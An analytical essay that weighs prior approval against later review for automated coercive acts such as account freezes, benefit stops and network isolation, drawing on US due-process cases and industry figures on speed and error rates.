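# Prior authorisation and after-the-fact review of automated coercive acts at machine speed

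## Automated coercive acts and the problem of speed

Banks, public agencies, hospitals and armed forces use software that acts against people without asking a member of staff first. A fraud system blocks a customer's card, a benefits system stops a payment, a security program cuts a computer off from its network, and a ship's gun fires at whatever its radar has classed as a missile. These are automated coercive acts, meaning that a machine carries them out without a fresh human decision and they take or restrict someone's liberty, property, access or physical safety against their will. The law has long controlled coercion by requiring permission beforehand, as with a search warrant, and by examining the act later, as in a hearing after an arrest. Machines make it harder to choose between the two because some act faster than a person can read what they are about to do.

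In 2021 a group of eleven hospitals in the Dordogne, in south-western France, chose security software made by the British company Darktrace. *Major French Hospital Group Stops Ransomware Attack with Darktrace AI* (Darktrace, 2022) describes an attack on the group two months after the software was installed. Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. The software was running in "human confirmation mode", so the hospitals' security team had to approve each action it suggested. When the ransomware began to spread quickly and threaten medical devices in emergency departments, the team switched the software to "active mode", in which it acted alone, and the attack stopped. Darktrace sells the product, and its account includes neither timings nor a count of actions that hit the wrong machine, so it is unclear whether the team could have saved the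 network while still approving each action.

Suppose one of those actions cut off a workstation on a ward. The hospital had bought the software and wanted it to do such things, but the doctor using the workstation, who could no longer open a patient's record, had not agreed to it. In active mode this is an automated coercive act, whereas in confirmation mode a human makes the decision and the software carries it out. Confirmation mode is a form of prior authorisation, a rule that an act may not happen until someone or something other than the actor has approved it. Without it, the doctor has to rely on after-the-fact review, which is the examination of an act once it has happened, with power to reverse it, compensate for it or punish it. For example, an analyst might read the log the next morning, find that the workstation was clean and reconnect it.

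People want prior authorisation or after-the-fact review because the machine is sometimes wrong. The catch rate of a reviewer or check is the share of wrongful acts it stops. An act's reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost people can undo its effects. In 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus program for business customers made it treat a harmless file as a threat, which disabled at least thousands of computers. Deccan Herald's *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk* reports that about a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients who had no traumatic injuries. At one multinational company 50,000 machines kept restarting, and InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* describes a repair that a technician had to make at each one. Reversibility was poor for McAfee's customers because the damage from a single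 download had to be repaired in person, machine by machine.

### From microseconds to days

Financial exchanges are at the fast end of the scale. Trading is not coercion, but software has had to check other software at full speed for longer in trading than in any other field. Deutsche Börse, which operates the derivatives exchange Eurex, published its own measurements in *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025). In Eurex's most active products, around ten trading firms respond to a market update in under 2.83 microseconds (millionths of a second). *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that when several firms race to trade on the same outdated share price, the race lasts 79 microseconds on average and most commonly between 5 and 10.

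People react roughly 80,000 times more slowly than those firms' computers. For *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The mean response took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correcting for equipment delays, and participants spent about 131 of those milliseconds noticing the target. They had nothing to decide, so a quarter of a second is the minimum for any human involvement. A person who has to read two lines about a case and form a view needs many seconds more.

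Cyber containment takes seconds to minutes. Microsoft has published a timeline of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Microsoft's Defender software cut an infected computer off from the network. The first serious alerts came at 09:23:20. The software spent the next 102 seconds correlating them and selecting a response. It began the isolation at 09:25:16 and completed it 12 seconds later, 128 seconds after those first alerts. An analyst already at the screen might have had time to approve or refuse the isolation, but not one who had to be woken. Microsoft puts the precision of these verdicts at 99%, which implies that about one isolation in a hundred affects a computer that was not compromised. Staff can release the computer, and the isolation also expires automatically.

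A Thai anti-scam centre froze 2,004 bank accounts in one week, on average within 15 minutes of a victim's complaint, according to Bangkok Post's *2,000 scam-hit bank accounts frozen*. In Malaysia, an automated portal cut the time needed to trace stolen money by 75%, to 30 minutes, according to Bernama's *National Fraud Portal Cuts Fund-tracing Time To 30 Minutes, Boosts Frozen Funds* (2024). Authorities act this quickly because stolen money moves fast. Malaysia's home minister said in Bernama's *Online Scammers Can Drain 90 Percent Of Funds Within 10 Minutes* that criminal syndicates move 80 to 90% of a victim's balance through layers of other accounts in three to ten minutes. If both Malaysian figures are right, even the faster trace usually ends after most of the money has left the first account, and the freeze catches whatever remains in the later accounts.

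Benefit decisions are among the least urgent automated coercive acts. A program may compute a decision to stop a benefit in a millisecond, but the decision can nearly always wait some days to take effect, because agencies pay most benefits weekly or monthly. Under United States federal rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, an agency must normally send notice at least ten days before it ends or reduces someone's coverage.

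Machine speed is a tempo at which an act must happen, or does happen, before a person could perceive the case and respond. A great deal of automated coercion happens this fast without needing to. Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank fell short in communicating its scam concerns* (2026) describes a New Zealand customer whose bank blocked her card and restricted her online banking after a $1,000 transaction triggered its fraud detection system. She got both back the next morning, after talking to a member of staff. Less than a month later, a $2,000 transaction set off the same sequence. There was a case for stopping each payment at once, since money sent to a scammer may not come back. The case for shutting her out of everything else overnight is weaker, though a thief with her password could have tried again within the hour.

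British rules separate the urgent part of an automated coercive act from the rest. Banks may delay a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours while they investigate it, as the Treasury minister Lucy Rigby told Parliament (Rigby, 2026, *Bank Services*). Software can impose this hold instantly. The hold restricts the customer's property, but only mildly, and it gives a person up to three days to decide whether anything harsher should follow.

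### Throughput and latency

Approval of each act can fail because throughput is too low or because latency is too high, two problems that people often confuse. Throughput is the number of acts that a checking process can handle in a given time. Latency is the delay that a check adds to a single act. An organisation can increase throughput by hiring more reviewers, but it cannot eliminate latency that way.

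The number of reviewers who must be at work at any moment equals the number of acts per second multiplied by the number of seconds each review takes. If each review takes 30 seconds, a system that performs 1,000 acts a second needs 30,000 reviewers at work day and night, and a system that performs one act a second needs 30. Staffing one desk around the clock takes a little over four people on 40-hour weeks, so the first system would have to employ about 126,000 reviewers, which is absurd for almost any purpose. The second would have to employ about 126, roughly the staff of a medium-sized call centre.

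Most coercive systems carry out far fewer than one act a second. Malaysian authorities froze 138,915 accounts over suspected scams in 2025, according to Fintech News Malaysia, an average of one every 227 seconds. Reviewing each freeze for thirty seconds would take about 1,160 hours a year, less than one full-time job. Half an hour each, which is closer to what a careful review needs, would keep eight people busy around the clock. A country that freezes accounts on this scale could have a person review every freeze, and would need fewer reviewers if the true number is smaller.

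However, attacks come in bursts, which averages hide. If security software flags 500 computers in one minute and three analysts spend 30 seconds on each, they need 5,000 seconds to review them all, and the last computer waits about 83 minutes. Automated systems can fall behind in the same way. Deutsche Börse reports that in very short bursts, orders can arrive at its trading system faster than the system can process them, so a queue forms and later orders take longer. A shortage of throughput therefore shows up as latency, and it is hard to tell the two apart from inside the queue.

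The delay that a human check adds has two parts, the wait in the queue and the review itself. Enough staff can cut the wait to almost nothing, but they can't cut the review below the time one person takes to do it. If an act must happen within 50 milliseconds, no number of reviewers can approve it in time, because even the fastest person takes about four times that long to press a button. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for deciding how far security software should act alone, tests for this limit by dividing the time available for the decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. When the result is below one, a person can't approve each act individually, so the organisation must either fix limits in advance or not automate the act at all, an option that discussions of speed tend to omit.

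Shortening each review also raises throughput, but it defeats most of the purpose of reviewing. If reviewers take three seconds instead of 30, three people can do the work of 30 and the queue disappears. Ghanem warns that high volume degrades review into rubber-stamping in this way. The staffing calculations above assume that a 30-second review is worth something, which depends on how many wrongful acts human approvers catch.

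### The paralysis-or-exemption dilemma

Engineers distinguish three arrangements by the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before the machine carries it out. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and people learn of it afterwards, if at all. Ghanem describes a drift from the first arrangement to the last, which happens because overseers stop checking a system that is usually right and because people remove approval steps that become bottlenecks by taking longer than the act. The definition in the European Union's AI Act includes all three arrangements. It covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", which Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, read as ranging from confirmation of each action to full autonomy.

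One organisation can use several of these arrangements at once. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, describes a tiered practice in which office computers that show malicious activity may go offline automatically, while disconnecting a life-critical device typically requires clinical approval. This is sensible given the harm a mistaken disconnection could do, but the same devices can also be the most dangerous to leave connected. At the Dordogne hospitals, the threat to devices in emergency departments led the team to give up approval.

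Worries of this kind add up to a general argument against prior authorisation, the paralysis-or-exemption dilemma. It claims that approving each act either stops a fast system from working or leads to exceptions that leave most acts unapproved. Set out in steps, with the position that rejects each premise in brackets, it runs:

1. Prior authorisation means that every single act receives its own approval. (Advance approval of whole classes of acts denies this.)
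2. Only a person can give that approval. (Automatic checks before each act deny this.)
3. Most of the acts of a fast system must take effect before a person could examine them. (Approval of each act denies this.)
4. So a rule without exceptions keeps most acts from happening in time, and the system no longer does its job. This is paralysis, and it follows from 1, 2 and 3.
5. A rule that exempts the urgent acts leaves most acts unapproved. This is exemption, and it follows from the same three premises.
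6. An act that nobody approved beforehand lacks adequate control, whatever happens afterwards. (Review after the act denies this.)
7. So the choice is between a system that does not work and a system without adequate control.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 3 is a factual claim that seems false for benefits and much of banking, but plausible for some cyber containment. Some critics of prior approval replace it with the claim that there are too many acts for any affordable staff to review. That claim depends on how many reviewers would be needed, and it is false on the Malaysian figures.

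Those who deny premise 2 propose an automatic pre-check, in which software tests each act against limits that people have already set before the act takes effect. Stock exchanges and brokers use such checks. This fully solves the latency problem, but it is unclear whether fixed limits can identify a wrongful act that is not unusually large or frequent.

Those who deny premise 1 propose standing authorisation, in which a human approves a defined class of acts in advance, within stated limits. Ghanem favours this for urgent security decisions and would confine the class to acts that the organisation can reverse within a tolerable time. The switch to active mode in the Dordogne was a crude version of standing authorisation. One decision covered everything the software did next, and Darktrace mentions no limits on it.

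Premise 6 is a judgement about what counts as control, and it depends largely on whether the harm can be reversed. An apology and a reconnection may make up for an hour without a workstation, but not for a diagnosis missed during that hour. Later confirmation is a possible compromise here too. An urgent act may begin without approval but must go to an approver within a fixed time, and the exemption expires unless somebody renews it.

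Premise 3 and step 5 depend mainly on the word "most". If one act in twenty is urgent, an exception for urgent acts leaves 95% of them under the approval rule, and the dilemma has no second horn. That holds only if the exception covers nothing but the urgent acts. In the Dordogne, the emergency concerned a single attack, but the switch used to respond to it lifted the approval requirement from every action the software took until somebody switched it back.

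## The case for approval before each act

In the Dordogne, the security team that had to approve each of the software's actions was also responsible for stopping the attack. People who favour prior authorisation usually want approval to come instead from someone with no stake in the result. They draw on two American legal procedures, the search warrant and the hearing that an agency must offer before it stops someone's welfare payments.

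### The search warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and sets the conditions for a warrant. A police officer who wants to search a house writes down the facts that point to a crime and swears they are true. A magistrate, a judicial officer independent of the police, then decides whether those facts amount to probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing the search will find evidence of a crime. The magistrate can refuse the application or narrow it. A warrant must describe the particular place the police may search and the people or things they may seize. The occupant takes no part in the application and normally learns of the warrant when the police arrive.

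The sworn application is also a record that the officer makes before anyone knows what the search will find. Bar-Gill and Friedman (2012), in *Taking Warrants Seriously*, follow the legal scholar William Stuntz in arguing that this makes lying harder, because an officer can't invent details to fit a discovery that hasn't happened yet.

Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Johnson v. United States* (1948) gives the standard explanation of why the officer should not judge the case. One evening an informer told a Seattle detective that people were smoking opium in a hotel. An hour or more later, the detective went there with four federal narcotics agents, who recognised the smell and followed it to a room. A woman let them in, and they found opium and smoking equipment that was still warm. The Supreme Court reversed her conviction, even though Jackson accepted that a magistrate might have issued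 a warrant based on the smell.

Jackson did not dispute the officers' inference, but he held that a "neutral and detached magistrate" had to draw it, rather than an officer "engaged in the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime". If good evidence excused the police from asking a magistrate, people's homes would be secure only at the discretion of the police. The officers' only reasons for not asking were inconvenience and a slight delay, which Jackson thought were never very convincing. Nobody was fleeing, and no evidence was likely to disappear except the smell.

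The people who set software's thresholds have goals of their own, even though the software has no career to advance. A bank that has to refund stolen money loses more from missing a fraud than from leaving a customer without a card for an evening, so it has a reason to block too readily. Jackson's argument applies to that bank about as well as it did to the detective. European law normally requires independent approval before the police use live face recognition, for similar reasons.

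### Hearings before the loss

Police apply for warrants in secret because a suspect who knew about the search could destroy the evidence. Where there is no such danger, the person affected can take part in the decision. Twenty New York City residents sued after officials stopped their welfare payments or prepared to do so, and the Supreme Court decided their case, *Goldberg v. Kelly*, in 1970. One of the residents, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs.

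The city already checked these decisions before stopping payments. A caseworker had to discuss any doubts with the recipient, a supervisor had to agree, and the recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official for a review and send in a written statement. After the payments stopped, the recipient could have a full hearing before an independent state officer, and anyone who won got back all the money wrongly withheld.

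The Court held that this was not enough. Recipients could not speak to the official who made the final decision or question the witnesses against them, and many could not write well enough to argue their case on paper. Brennan required notice with reasons, a chance to speak and to question witnesses, and permission to bring a lawyer. The decision-maker had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the original decision, and had to give reasons based on the evidence at the hearing. The hearing did not have to be a full trial.

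Later repayment could not undo the harm of wrongly stopping welfare, because welfare pays for food and housing. Brennan wrote that losing it may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", and someone looking for the next meal will struggle to fight a bureaucracy. The wait could also be long. State rules required a hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within 12 more, but the officials' side conceded in court that they did not keep to these limits. Brennan accepted that, under the ruling, the state would go on paying some ineligible people and would probably never get the money back. He also confined the ruling to people in desperate need, and thought that a blacklisted government contractor or a dismissed official was not in the same position.

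Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972) extended the right to a prior hearing to seizures of ordinary household goods. Margarita Fuentes had bought a gas stove and a stereo from Firestone in instalments, and she still owed about $200 when she and the company disagreed over servicing the stove. Firestone filled in a form, a court clerk signed and stamped it, and a deputy sheriff took both items the same day. In a companion case from Pennsylvania, a deputy sheriff who knew the forms had used them in a custody dispute to get an order to seize his son's clothes, furniture and toys.

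The Court held, by four votes to three, that the hearing must take place while the loss can still be prevented. Both states required a form of prior approval, since an official had to issue the order, but nobody had to look at the evidence. An automated system that needs only a clerk's click before each act would have the same defect.

Fuentes also bears on frozen money. In 1975 the U.S. Supreme Court faulted Georgia's highest court for overlooking Fuentes when it upheld garnishment, in which a court orders a third party, such as a bank, to hold a debtor's money. However, these constitutional rules bind governments and normally do not cover a private bank that freezes an account on its own initiative. The cases are therefore at most persuasive authority in much of banking.

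### Five arguments for asking first

Some harms cannot be repaired. Hunger is the clearest example in these cases, and Bar-Gill and Friedman add the shock of having police burst into one's home, which they think can't be measured in money. The argument for prior approval is strong for harms like these, but the U.S. Supreme Court in Fuentes applied it to the taking of a stereo, reasoning that no later award can undo the fact that an arbitrary taking has occurred. That reasoning applies to every wrong, however small, so it doesn't help decide which acts need approval first. Waiting can cause permanent losses too. In Goldberg the loss from waiting fell on the state, which could bear it far more easily than a destitute family could. But when a bank hesitates over a suspicious payment, the customer may suffer from a wrong decision either way.

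A second argument for prior approval is that after-the-fact review can depend on the affected person starting a case. Under Pennsylvania's law, people whose goods the sheriff had taken could get a hearing only by starting one themselves, and none of the four people in the companion case had tried. In Florida, a buyer could recover the goods within three days by posting a bond worth twice their value. Fuentes said nobody told her about this option. By her count, no defendant used the procedure in 442 such cases in Dade County's small-claims courts in 1969.

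That figure is weak evidence of how many of the seizures were wrong. People who are behind on payments for a stove can seldom put up double its price, and Justice Byron White argued in dissent that sellers had little to gain from false claims of default. The figure does suggest that people may never use a remedy that depends on their own money and initiative. But later confirmation puts the burden on the bank or agency without making it wait, because it has to bring each act to an approver soon afterwards. The argument therefore counts against review that depends on complaints, and much less against other kinds of after-the-fact review. Even under Goldberg, the recipient had to ask for the hearing, though the payments continued in the meantime.

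Hindsight is a more serious problem for after-the-fact review. American courts enforce the Fourth Amendment mainly by excluding evidence that the police obtained unlawfully. As Bar-Gill and Friedman explain, only defendants with something to exclude can benefit from this rule, so judges mostly see searches that succeeded. Enforcing the law may then require them to free someone who is plainly guilty. When Judge Harold Baer excluded a trunk full of cocaine and heroin, both main candidates in the 1996 presidential election attacked him. Bar-Gill and Friedman think that many judges avoid excluding evidence by stretching the law to approve what the police did. A magistrate who decides before the search doesn't know what the police will find and has to take seriously the chance that the person is innocent.

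This bias may be weaker for automated acts. People complain about frozen accounts and stopped benefits partly because the system made a mistake, so a reviewer who works from complaints probably sees too many mistakes rather than too few. The bias could return where success is easy to see, as when an analyst finds ransomware on a computer that the software cut off. An organisation could remove most of the bias without requiring prior approval, by giving reviewers a random sample of acts and hiding the outcomes.

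Many victims of coercive acts never learn of them. If the police secretly tap an innocent person's phone and hear nothing of interest, there is no trial at which to object. The application for approval may be the only time anyone considers that person's interests. Most automated coercive acts are harder to miss, because people notice when a card or a benefit stops. But they may not learn that software made the decision, or on what grounds, and without knowing this they can't tell whether there is anything to contest. A duty to notify them would deal with this with less work than approving every act. The risk that victims never find out is therefore a strong argument for prior approval of secret surveillance, but a fairly weak one for prior approval of acts by banks and benefit agencies.

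The last argument is that applying for a warrant takes effort, and Bar-Gill and Friedman think much of the benefit comes from this effort rather than from the magistrate's decision. An officer who has to write out reasons stops to think, and drops some searches that had seemed sensible. An officer who expects a refusal doesn't apply. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that a magistrate is careless, since a strict magistrate who deters weak applications may have an equally high rate. Bar-Gill and Friedman also propose assigning magistrates at random, so that the police cannot pick a lenient one.

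Their best evidence comes from Pittsburgh, where a court-supervised settlement required officers to record every search in detail and to get consent in writing when a search relied on it. Police there carried out about 6 searches a year per 1,000 residents, against 53 in Los Angeles, and crime in Pittsburgh stayed level or kept falling. But the two cities differ in many ways, and Bar-Gill and Friedman acknowledge that Pittsburgh's officers may have left some searches unrecorded. The settlement also did not require officers to ask anyone outside the police before they searched, so the evidence supports requiring records and written consent rather than a magistrate's approval.

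Of the arguments for prior approval, the one from friction applies least well to machines. A program can produce reasons in a fraction of a second, as often as necessary. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, cites a case study in which generative AI cut the time needed to draft a request for orthopaedic surgery from 1–2 hours to 10 minutes. When applying takes so little effort, the approver has to screen out weak requests that applicants would once have been reluctant to make. An organisation could restore some friction by charging the department that runs the software for each request, or by capping the number of requests, so that the people who set the thresholds have a reason to avoid weak ones.

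### Human approval for refusals only

Approvers would have less to do if only the decisions that hurt someone needed a human. In June 2026, MACPAC recommended such a rule for "prior authorization", the permission that American doctors must often get from a patient's health insurer before giving a treatment. Software could still grant permission by itself. A person with suitable expertise would have to make every decision to refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary, or to allow less of it than the doctor requested, and would have to base the decision on the individual patient's needs.

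The proposal is advice to the federal government, not law, and it does not cover refusals for administrative reasons such as an incomplete form. It would change little at many insurers. The states and health plans that MACPAC interviewed said that people already review their medical refusals, and by the end of 2025 six states had passed laws requiring health plans to do this. The proposal treats approvals and refusals differently because a wrongful approval costs the programme money, whereas a wrongful refusal can deprive a patient of necessary care. MACPAC also worries about biased data and programming errors. One patient advocate told it that a coding error in a state's algorithm had led to refusals for large numbers of people.

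How much work the rule saves depends on how many requests the software can't approve. MACPAC does not give an overall refusal rate for Medicaid. The nearest figure in its report comes from a Senate investigation of one private plan in Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people. The plan refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating parts of the process. Out of 10,000 requests, a human would have had to review 1,090 at the first rate and 2,270 at the second, plus those the software referred but the reviewer then approved. The rule might therefore remove three-quarters or more of the work in a plan like this one, but the reviewers' load would double if the software refused twice as often.

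The asymmetry does not reduce the number of decisions people have to check in a fraud system, which already lets nearly all payments through without asking anyone, and where every freeze is an adverse act. The same is true of cutting off computers, and of weapons, where every shot is adverse and the debate is mainly about speed. Where the asymmetry does reduce the number of checks, it does not shorten the delay when an adverse act is urgent.

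Prior approval also protects some people better than others. A welfare recipient keeps an existing benefit while the reviewer works, but a patient who has asked for an operation has to wait for it, and a slow human check can do some of the same harm as a refusal. MACPAC notes that new federal rules cut the time allowed for a standard decision in Medicaid managed care from 14 days to 7.

### The objection from scale

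Justice Hugo Black, dissenting from Brennan's opinion in *Goldberg*, made an early version of the paralysis argument. With more than nine million Americans receiving public assistance and the lists changing constantly, he did not think the Constitution should "paralyze the government's efforts to protect itself" against paying people who were entitled to nothing. He also predicted that the Court would demand full judicial review and free lawyers before any benefit stopped, but in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) it declined even to extend *Goldberg* to disability benefits.

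The main objection today to requiring approval before each act is that warrants and hearings were designed for acts that were few and slow. Even the police conduct most searches without a warrant. Bar-Gill and Friedman estimate that American police carry out about 8.6 million searches a year, not counting arrests, and obtain fewer than 100,000 search warrants. The estimate is rough, since it extrapolates from a handful of cities, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for most searches to have warrants. If the police rarely get approval before a search, it seems odd to require it for every act by software that acts far more often.

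Defenders can answer that the small number of warrants reflects choice more than capacity. Bar-Gill and Friedman want a warrant whenever there is time to get one, and they note that police can now reach a judge by telephone or video. They calculate that the country would need about a million warrants a year if self-screening cut searches to a tenth, as the comparison with Pittsburgh suggests. Even 8.6 million would be possible. *Unwarranted Warrants?* reports a median time of three minutes for electronic applications in Utah. At that rate, 8.6 million warrants would require about 215 full-time judges, or about 2,150 at half an hour each. Delay would still be a problem, because three minutes is longer than Microsoft's software took to cut off the infected computer at QNET.

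A bolder reply is that scale makes a neutral decision more necessary. Bar-Gill and Friedman cite a study in which observers accompanied the police in one American city and judged about 30% of the searches unconstitutional. At that rate, more searches mean more wrongful ones. A machine can also repeat one mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices, as the faulty Medicaid algorithm did with the patients it refused.

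This is a good reason not to leave the operator as the only judge of its own system, but it does not always support approval of each act. A reviewer who sees one refusal at a time may find each plausible and miss the coding error that caused them all. Someone testing the program could find that error and fix it for everybody. Approval of each act works better when the mistake is in the facts of a single case. Testing New York's rules would not have shown whether Juan DeJesus used drugs, because an official had to hear from him to find out.

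## The case for acting first and reviewing afterwards

Long before American courts gave welfare recipients like Juan DeJesus a hearing in advance, they allowed officials to act first and hold the hearing later. In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors told a cold storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they believed had gone putrid. A city ordinance required inspectors to seize and destroy such food "forthwith". The company refused, so the inspectors stopped all goods from entering or leaving its warehouse. The company sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled it to a hearing before anyone destroyed the poultry, and that there was plenty of time for one because the poultry would keep for another three months in cold storage.

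The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company in *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). Justice Rufus Peckham held that a city protecting public health did not have to hold a hearing before destroying food if the owner could have one afterwards. The inspectors' opinion that the poultry was bad did not bind the owner, who could sue them for destroying it. The inspectors would then have to prove to a jury that it had been bad, and pay for it if they failed.

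Peckham answered the point about the three months by saying that someone would probably have to guard the barrels, which would cost money and might not work. He left it largely to legislators to decide what counted as an emergency. His worry about guards hardly applies to frozen money, since software can hold a payment for a week at almost no cost. The company's lawyer also argued that destroying the poultry would destroy the evidence the owner needed for a later lawsuit, and Peckham's opinion does not address this. Automated systems can create the same problem. If a program doesn't keep the data it acted on, someone who reviews the act a month later may be unable to tell whether it was right.

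### The three factors in Mathews

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) allowed an agency to stop a man's disability payments before a hearing, even though the agency, unlike inspectors who find rotten meat, had no obvious reason to hurry. Eldridge had received benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that he seemed to have recovered. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. His payments stopped that summer, and he sued for the kind of hearing that welfare recipients had won in Goldberg.

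Justice Lewis Powell, writing for six of the eight justices who took part, held that courts should weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a wrongful loss, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that those safeguards would require.

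Powell thought Eldridge's interest was weaker than a welfare recipient's, because disability benefits did not depend on poverty. He also thought an oral hearing would add little, since doctors' written reports settled most cases. Hearings for everyone would be expensive, and recipients would have a strong incentive to ask for one if payments continued in the meantime. Eldridge could have a full hearing later and would receive full back pay if he won.

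Mathews supports acting first less strongly than this outcome suggests. Before the payments stopped, the agency had to give Eldridge its reasons and a summary of the evidence, let him see his file, and consider his reply. He lacked only an oral hearing beforehand, whereas a customer whose account freezes automatically usually gets no warning.

The two sides in Mathews also disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. Reviewers reversed 58.6% of the decisions that recipients appealed after asking the agency to reconsider, but the overall reversal rate was only 3.3%. Powell gave these figures little weight, partly because recipients could add new evidence at every stage. Neither figure is a good estimate of the error rate. People who persist with an appeal probably have better cases than most, and using the overall rate assumes the agency was right about everyone who gave up. An agency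 that cites how few of its freezes it reverses makes the same assumption about customers who never complained.

### Applying the factors to a frozen account

Suppose a government agency runs software that freezes bank accounts. On a Friday evening it freezes the account of a woman who has just sold her car. A large deposit from a stranger, followed by a transfer to someone else, made her look like a money mule, a person who passes on stolen funds. If her bank had frozen the account on its own initiative, the constitutional test would normally not apply, but the same considerations would matter.

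Her interest depends on how long the freeze lasts and what other money she has. Powell expected that many disability recipients could fall back on savings, family earnings or welfare. If she has savings at another bank, she may lose little over a weekend. If this is her only account and she has no cash, she can't buy food, and she is closer to the position of the recipients in Goldberg.

The risk of error can be high even when the software is accurate. Suppose criminals use 1,000 out of a million accounts, and the software freezes 90% of these and 0.1% of the honest ones. That is 900 criminal accounts and 999 honest ones, so more than half of the freezes are mistakes.

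An official who looked at her transactions before the freeze might not do much better than the software, because the sale of the car isn't in the data. Hearing from her would help far more, unlike in Eldridge's case, where the doctors had already put most of the relevant facts in writing. But the agency can't ask her before the freeze without also warning the real money mules, who would move the money. The most valuable safeguard is therefore a hearing soon after the freeze.

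The government has a strong interest in acting at once, since stolen money can leave an account within minutes. Its interest in avoiding hearings is weaker than it was in Mathews. When an agency keeps paying a disability benefit during an appeal, it spends money it may never recover. A frozen account holds the customer's own money, or a victim's, so a hearing mostly takes staff time.

Together, these factors support freezing the account without asking anyone first, then hearing from her within a day or so. Urgency justifies the first few hours of the freeze, but once the money can't leave, the agency gains much less from each further day while her losses grow. The agency could also let her spend a limited amount on food and rent. A court might be more lenient with the agency, because the test has no common unit for comparing a missed rent payment with the cost of an office. Powell also told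 courts to give substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who run a programme, which favours whoever designed the procedure.

### Whether a software error is random

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981) concerned an unplanned loss. A Nebraska prisoner ordered hobby materials worth $23.50 by post, and they arrived while he was in segregation. Normal procedure required him to sign for the packages himself, but two people who worked in the prison's hobby centre signed instead, and the packages disappeared. He sued in federal court, claiming that the state had taken his property without due process.

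Justice William Rehnquist concluded from earlier cases, including Cold Storage, that later review can be enough when the state has to act quickly or can't practicably offer a meaningful hearing beforehand. Either way, the person must have a meaningful chance to challenge the loss afterwards. The state couldn't practicably have given the prisoner a hearing first, because his loss came from a "random and unauthorized act" by an employee and the state could not predict when such an act would happen. Nebraska also had a claims procedure that could have paid him the full value of the materials.

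An agency whose program wrongly stops someone's benefit might offer the same defence, arguing that nobody authorised the bug or knew when it would cause an error. If a court agreed, the agency would need only a procedure for paying claims afterwards.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990) makes that defence much harder. In December 1981 someone found Darrell Burch wandering along a Florida highway, bruised, disoriented and believing he was in heaven. Staff at a state mental hospital had him sign forms requesting voluntary admission, and the hospital kept him for 149 days without a hearing. Florida had a separate procedure, with a judge and a lawyer, for patients who did not or could not consent, but nobody had to check which procedure a new patient needed. The staff argued that any mistake they made was random and unauthorised, so Burch could sue only for damages under state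 law.

The Court rejected this argument by five votes to four and allowed Burch's constitutional claim to proceed. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the state could easily foresee that a mentally ill person might sign a form without understanding it. Any such mistake would happen at a known point, when staff handed the patient the form. The state could have prevented it by using a suitable procedure it already had. The staff could not call their conduct unauthorised in the relevant sense, since Florida had given them the power to admit patients and the duty to protect them.

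A coding error in a benefits program fails on all of these points. The harm occurs at a known step, when the program stops a payment. The agency could have tested the program on old cases, or sent a notice and waited for objections. It also gave the program the power to stop payments. Unlike the loss of a parcel, which is an isolated event, a faulty line of code produces the same wrong result for everyone whose circumstances trigger it.

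Other decisions support this reading. In *Logan v. Zimmerman Brush Co.* (1982), an Illinois commission accidentally scheduled a meeting five days after a legal deadline, and state law then automatically extinguished a worker's discrimination claim. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as a random loss, because the state's own system had destroyed the claim. A clerk's slip combined with an automatic rule is quite close to a software error. *Haygood v. Younger*, a federal appeals case, concerned how officials had calculated a prisoner's sentence. *Postdeprivation Remedies Don't Bar Section 1983 Actions Based on Non-Random Acts*, a law review note, reports that the court held that prisoners can sue if a state uses established policies to take away a major liberty interest without first holding a hearing.

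Statistical errors are harder to classify. An agency may know that its software is wrong about one person in a hundred without knowing which one. Nebraska could likewise have guessed that its prisons would lose some parcels each year, but it did not know when. The agency knows when each freeze takes place and is unsure only whether it is justified. Every welfare office is in that position when it decides to end someone's benefits, and the Court in Goldberg still required a hearing. A known false-positive rate is therefore a reason to provide safeguards.

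Some failures are random in Parratt's sense, such as a hardware fault that corrupts a record or an intruder who takes over the system and maliciously freezes accounts. The Court had already extended Parratt to a guard accused of deliberately destroying a prisoner's property, since a state can't hold a hearing before misconduct it can't predict. But an agency could not easily use this argument for an AI system that made a surprising decision within its permissions. Blackmun objected to Florida's "broadly delegated, uncircumscribed power" over patients, and an agency that gives software wide permissions with few limits has done something similar.

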